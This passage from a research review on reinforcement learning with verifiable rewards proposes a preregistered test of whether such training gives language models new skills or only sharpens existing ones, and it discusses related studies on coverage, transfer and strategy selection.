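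To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would train one base model with a single recipe, keeping the training problems, rollouts per problem, token limit and learning rate constant. They would save a checkpoint each time the compute doubled and test every checkpoint, not only the best, on groups of problems defined by base coverage. Repeating the run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. A parallel run with the same compute but a steady supply of new problems would separate the effect of more training from that of more variety. If problems with zero base coverage became solvable only in the parallel run, variety would be the more likely cause.

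Such an experiment is feasible at a small scale. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. They grouped puzzles by difficulty, but a follow-up could instead sample each fine-tuned model thousands of times and group the puzzles by how often the model solved them.

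## What would a decisive test look like?

A decisive test would require both sides to name in advance the results that would prove them wrong. Researchers have already run experiments that meet part of this requirement.

### Existing tests that come close

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed their comparisons, statistical tests and the wording of their conclusions before the main run. They gave the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B faulty configurations and log excerpts from model-training jobs and asked it to diagnose the fault. A program scored the answers and could give partial credit. In a pilot, 15 steps of GRPO raised the average score from 0.311 to 0.314, while supervised training on 1,200 worked answers raised it to 0.785. They then amended their plan in writing to ask what GRPO adds after supervised training.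 They agreed to call a gain of less than about one percentage point "modest but measurable" at most, and to use strong language only for gains of at least five points.

After 60 steps, GRPO had added 0.22 points on hard problems (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on problems that differed in form from the training set (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is uncertain. Sagtani and Garg trained with only one random seed, so the interval reflects differences between problems but not between training runs, and correcting for testing two hypotheses would probably extend it to zero. They also drew only three attempts per problem, too few to show what the base model could already solve. But the whole study used $8.69 of compute, so binding commitments don't have to be expensive.

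In their analysis, the supervised model got the same score in all three attempts on 95 of the 160 hard problems it had not mastered. GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, so a larger test built mainly from such problems could produce a null result even if RLVR can teach new skills elsewhere.

Chen Yang, whose paired test confirmed few of the published crossings, came closer to measuring the limits of a base model. Yang started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a purely pretrained model, and trained it with four versions of GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, then measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and stayed behind, while the supervised model was ahead of it throughout.

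A decisive test has to follow individual problems, because these curves show only net changes in coverage. In other RLVR models that Yang examined, the whole loss at large k came from the 2–3% of base-solved problems that the trained model no longer solved, usually because it kept repeating one wrong answer. The trained model was typically two to seven times as likely as the base model to solve other problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts.

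### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal. Its numbers are conventions, which the two sides could change before the test but not afterwards.

The base model would have public pretraining data, so that both sides could search it for the test problems. After pretraining, the model would get only a short round of supervised training on easy examples, to teach it the answer format and when to stop. The researchers would settle the design on an existing model and run the test on the next model released in the same family. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends committing to a design before the confirmatory model exists, because settings that push one model towards a desired result often fail to do so with another. The rule for choosing the model must be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release.

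Each problem would ask for a short program built only from twenty operations defined in the prompt. The researchers would group the problems into thirty families by how the operations must combine, then train the model on twenty families and reserve ten to test transfer. The training problems would include some that the base model solves in 1–10% of attempts, because RLVR needs successes to reward.

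Before training, the researchers would measure how well the base model performs each operation, both alone and as the next step in a partly solved problem. They would need both measurements because some models in Qu's experiment could use an operation only inside a longer solution. Neither side could change the list of operations later. The researchers would repeat the procedure on newly written competition programming problems to test whether the result extends beyond an invented task.

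Both models would sample from their full distributions, without a top-p cutoff, at whichever temperature worked best for each on practice problems. The researchers would raise the token limit until it cut off fewer than 1% of either model's answers. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, shows how much the token limit matters by comparing 20 RLVR models with the reasoning models they started from. Under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RLVR models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44 on problems where the RLVR models finished more often and scored higher. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 0.80.

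The verifier would run each program on hidden test cases, with different cases for training and the final evaluation. People who didn't know which model had written each program would inspect a random sample of the programs that passed. Both sides would also have to define in advance which problems count. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment on verifiers that accept wrong answers, gives an estimated gap of 0.96 points under one definition of the exposed problems and 3.50 under another.

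A test can also turn out to be invalid and support neither side. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, the researchers put every threshold and prediction under version control before they saw the data. When an instrument failed a validity check, they recorded the prediction as unscoreable rather than as a pass or a failure. The proposed test would likewise be void if, for example, the inspectors rejected more than 5% of the programs that had passed.

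### Finding problems the base model cannot solve

The base model would make 4,096 attempts at each of 1,000 new problems from the training families. If it fails every attempt at a problem, its success rate on that problem is probably below about 0.07%. However, a problem that it solves once in 4,096 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of going unsolved and passing this screen.

The researchers would therefore draw 4,096 fresh attempts from the base model at each surviving problem and discard any problem it solved. That would reduce the chance of wrongly keeping the problem in the example to 14%. Even after a correction for searching through 1,000 problems, 8,192 failures would put the base model's success rate on each remaining problem below about 0.12%. Shan Yang's results show that a small sample can mislead badly. When each model had eight attempts, 144 physics problems were solved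 only by the RLVR model, but just 3.5% of them held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

Suppose 200 problems remain. The researchers would keep these out of training and train on other problems from the same families, with 64 problems per step, 16 attempts at each and a steady supply of new problems. They would test the model after 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and repeat the run with eight random seeds. A problem would count as newly solved only if at least 128 of 256 attempts were correct. A model with a true success rate of 40% on a problem would meet that standard less than once in 1,000 tests, while one with a rate of 60% would almost always meet it.

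Four comparisons would help to explain any gain:

| Comparison | What the researchers would do | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | Apply RLVR to problems that use none of the listed operations | The gain came from general habits, such as finishing answers |
| Random reward | Use the same problems but assign rewards by coin toss | The model needed no information about which answers were correct |
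| Supervised training | Fine-tune the base model on its own attempts that passed the verifier | The gain came from selecting good attempts, not from reinforcement learning in particular |
| Extra attempts | Spend the training compute on more attempts by the untrained base model | An equally expensive search would have found the same solutions |

The supervised comparison follows Li and Liu, who argue that ordinary demonstrations are the wrong benchmark for RLVR. If the demonstrations contain none of the rare successes a verifier would pick out, RLVR can do better simply because it had better examples. The random-reward comparison would also need eight seeds, and researchers would have to report the average across them, because Mao and colleagues found that a few lucky runs can produce most of the gain.

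A run of 4,000 steps generates about 4.1 million attempts, enough for 20,480 on each of the 200 test problems. If updating the model on an attempt takes about three times as much compute as generating it, the compute for the whole run could generate about 82,000 extra attempts per problem. This allows many more attempts than the comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which matches only the budget for generating answers.

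The researchers would also have to sample all of these attempts rather than extrapolate from a smaller number. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that it would take between a million and 100 million attempts to match the gains from reinforcement learning at writing programs that draw images. But the estimate comes from extending straight lines far beyond the data, and its baseline is an early checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run, not the model before that run.

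### What each result would refute

The two sides would first agree on what counts as a positive result:

- *Zero-coverage success*: in at least six of the eight runs, at least 20 of the 200 problems, from at least three families, become reliable by step 4,000, and at least ten more than in any of the three comparison runs that involve training. If two or fewer become reliable in at least six runs, the result is negative. Anything else is undecided.
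- *Transfer*: average accuracy on the ten untrained families rises by at least 10 percentage points more than in any of those comparison runs.
- *Dose-response*: between steps 2,000 and 4,000, average accuracy on the 200 problems doubles or rises by at least two percentage points, and sampling error can't explain the change.

Defenders of sharpening would commit to predicting no zero-coverage success, while defenders of new skills would predict both zero-coverage success and transfer.

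| Zero-coverage success | Transfer | Dose-response | What the result refutes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rising | The budgeted version of sharpening, and the claim that RLVR strengthens only the solutions it rewards | How much further training could go |
| Yes | Yes | Flat | The same two claims | Whether the plateau comes from the recipe or from RLVR itself |
| Yes | No | Rising | The budgeted version, and the prediction of transfer by step 4,000 | Ambiguous about transfer, which may come later |
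| Yes | No | Flat | The budgeted version, and the prediction of transfer | Whether such a narrow procedure deserves to be called a skill |
| No | Yes | Rising | The prediction of zero-coverage success by step 4,000, and the claim that RLVR strengthens only the solutions it rewards | Ambiguous about new skills, because a longer run might succeed |
| No | Yes | Flat | The same two claims | Whether other tasks or base models would give a different result |
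| No | No | Rising | Both new-skill predictions for step 4,000 | Ambiguous about new skills, because a longer run might succeed |
| No | No | Flat | Both new-skill predictions | Whether other tasks or base models would give a different result |

In the ambiguous rows, the losing side could propose a longer run as a new test, but that would not change the result of this one. No row refutes the strict version of sharpening, because that version allows any outcome. Transfer without success on zero-coverage problems fits a version of sharpening in which RLVR strengthens general procedures that the model already had.

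The extra attempts could also distinguish between two forms of the budgeted version, one with a limit of 8,192 attempts and one with a limit of 82,000. If the base model solved most of the newly reliable problems within 82,000 attempts, the result would refute the form with the smaller limit but not the one with the larger limit. Both sides should therefore register a prediction for each limit.

Testing the reweighting version requires another measurement, because the formula strictly applies only to training problems. The researchers would add two groups of problems to the training set: some with known base success rates, and some that had passed the 8,192-attempt screen. If training raised the success rate on the first group from 5% to 50%, multiplying the odds of success by 19, then under the formula the success rate on the screened problems could reach at most about 2%. Defenders of an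 approximate version could ask in advance for a tenfold margin in the odds, which would raise the limit to about 19%. A 50% success rate on the screened problems would refute the approximate version too.

### Is the question ill-posed?

Qu objects to the general question. *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) would replace it with a conditional one about what post-training can achieve on a given task from a given starting state of the base model.

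Qu's protocol measures the base model in two ways before training. First, the researchers estimate the probability that the model solves the whole problem within the largest feasible number of attempts. Second, they break a correct solution into primitive skills and test each one by giving the model the right intermediate result and telling it which operation to perform. The lowest success rate on any of these skills is the model's primitive coverage. The reference solutions must come from people, programs or other models, so that the trained model's behaviour can't influence the list of skills.

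The two measurements lead to different predictions:

| Whole problem | Primitive skills | What Qu expects from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Often solved | Reliable | Higher pass@1, with little change at large k |
| Rarely solved | Reliable | Gains at both small and large k if learning succeeds, though it may fail for lack of successes to reward |
| Rarely solved | Unreliable | Little gain until other training supplies the missing skills |
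| Often solved | Unreliable | No prediction until researchers check for a wrong list of skills, a faulty test or a shortcut |

Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If the model usually finishes with this help but rarely solves the problem alone, it probably has trouble putting the steps together.

The objection has merit, because a base model's accuracy alone poorly predicts what training will do. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints of the open model OLMo that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. In their best training runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. An average over many models and tasks would therefore depend mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

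The sharpening hypothesis is still testable despite this objection, because a failure in any one state would refute it. The objection applies more to the new-skill side, whose defenders would have to specify the conditions under which RLVR teaches new skills.

The protocol also can't predict whether a model will learn when it has the primitive skills but rarely solves the whole problem, because either outcome fits Qu's account. In Qu's own experiment, three models were in this state, and only one learned.

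Qu admits that the framework has no principled way to choose the cut-offs between states. This matters for the three models that could use one of the operations only inside a longer solution. They solved between 2% and 9% of the test problems within 64 attempts. Under Qu's scheme, a cut-off of 10% for whole problems would imply that these models needed other training before reinforcement learning could help much, while a cut-off of 1% would imply that something was probably wrong with the measurements. All three improved substantially with GRPO.

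The same criticism applies to the proposed test, since 4,096 attempts and a 50% success rate are conventions too. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses the objection that any single preregistered design is an arbitrary choice among many, and notes that researchers can also preregister an analysis of how the results vary across designs. The two sides could report results for success rates of 25%, 50% and 75% and for several limits on attempts, while agreeing that only one combination decides the test. A result that changed with a small shift in the threshold would still count, but readers could give it less weight.

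Qu also admits that no one has shown that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what the base model's success on whole problems already predicts. The proposed test could settle this with little extra work. Before training, the researchers would make two sets of predictions for each problem, one from whole-problem success alone and one that also used the primitive scores. On the 200 problems with no observed successes, the first set would be nearly the same for every problem, so any useful information in the primitive scores should make the second set more accurate there.

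### More than two mechanisms

*Select and Improve* (June 2026) replaces the choice between sharpening and new skills with two mechanisms. In strategy selection, the model learns which of its existing methods suits each problem. In strategy improvement, it learns to carry out a method with fewer mistakes.

The experiment used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers relabelled. The model either applies a series of steps to a known number (evaluation) or works out the starting number from the result (inversion). Supervised training on problems with two to five steps taught an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to work forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or either way at random. GRPO then trained each version on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives single-attempt accuracy (%) on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

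| Methods in supervised training | All problems | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 → 58.3 | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 → 50.8 | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both, at random | 47.0 → 95.7 | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. The backward-only model improved without selection, since it had no other method to choose. Its improvement was slower and required harder training problems. When GRPO used only problems with two to five steps, the model's accuracy on the longer problems fell from 24.5% to 18.4%.

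Selection can also look like simple sharpening. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the training set, about 90% of the model's solutions worked forwards. The model had learned to match methods to problems, but a researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that training had amplified one method.

The paper reports no new solution methods, but the experiment put little pressure on the model to develop one, because one of the two existing methods already worked well on each kind of problem. The classifier used to sort solutions was also designed to detect those two. The result is good evidence about what RLVR does when a suitable method is available, but weaker evidence about what it does otherwise.

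These mechanisms explain how a gain arises, but not whether it exceeds a stated limit. Making fewer mistakes per step could raise the success rate on a long problem from 10% to 90%, or from one in a million to 50%. The paper would call both strategy improvement, but only the second would refute the budgeted version of sharpening. A binding test would settle which had happened, regardless of what researchers called the mechanism.

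The proposed test could also examine the mechanisms if researchers sorted the correct solutions by method at each checkpoint. If selection is as fast as it was in *Select and Improve*, the model should have matched methods to problems by the first checkpoint, at 250 steps. If the model became reliable on a problem only after that, the improvement would need another explanation, such as fewer mistakes or a method the base model had not used in any of its recorded attempts.
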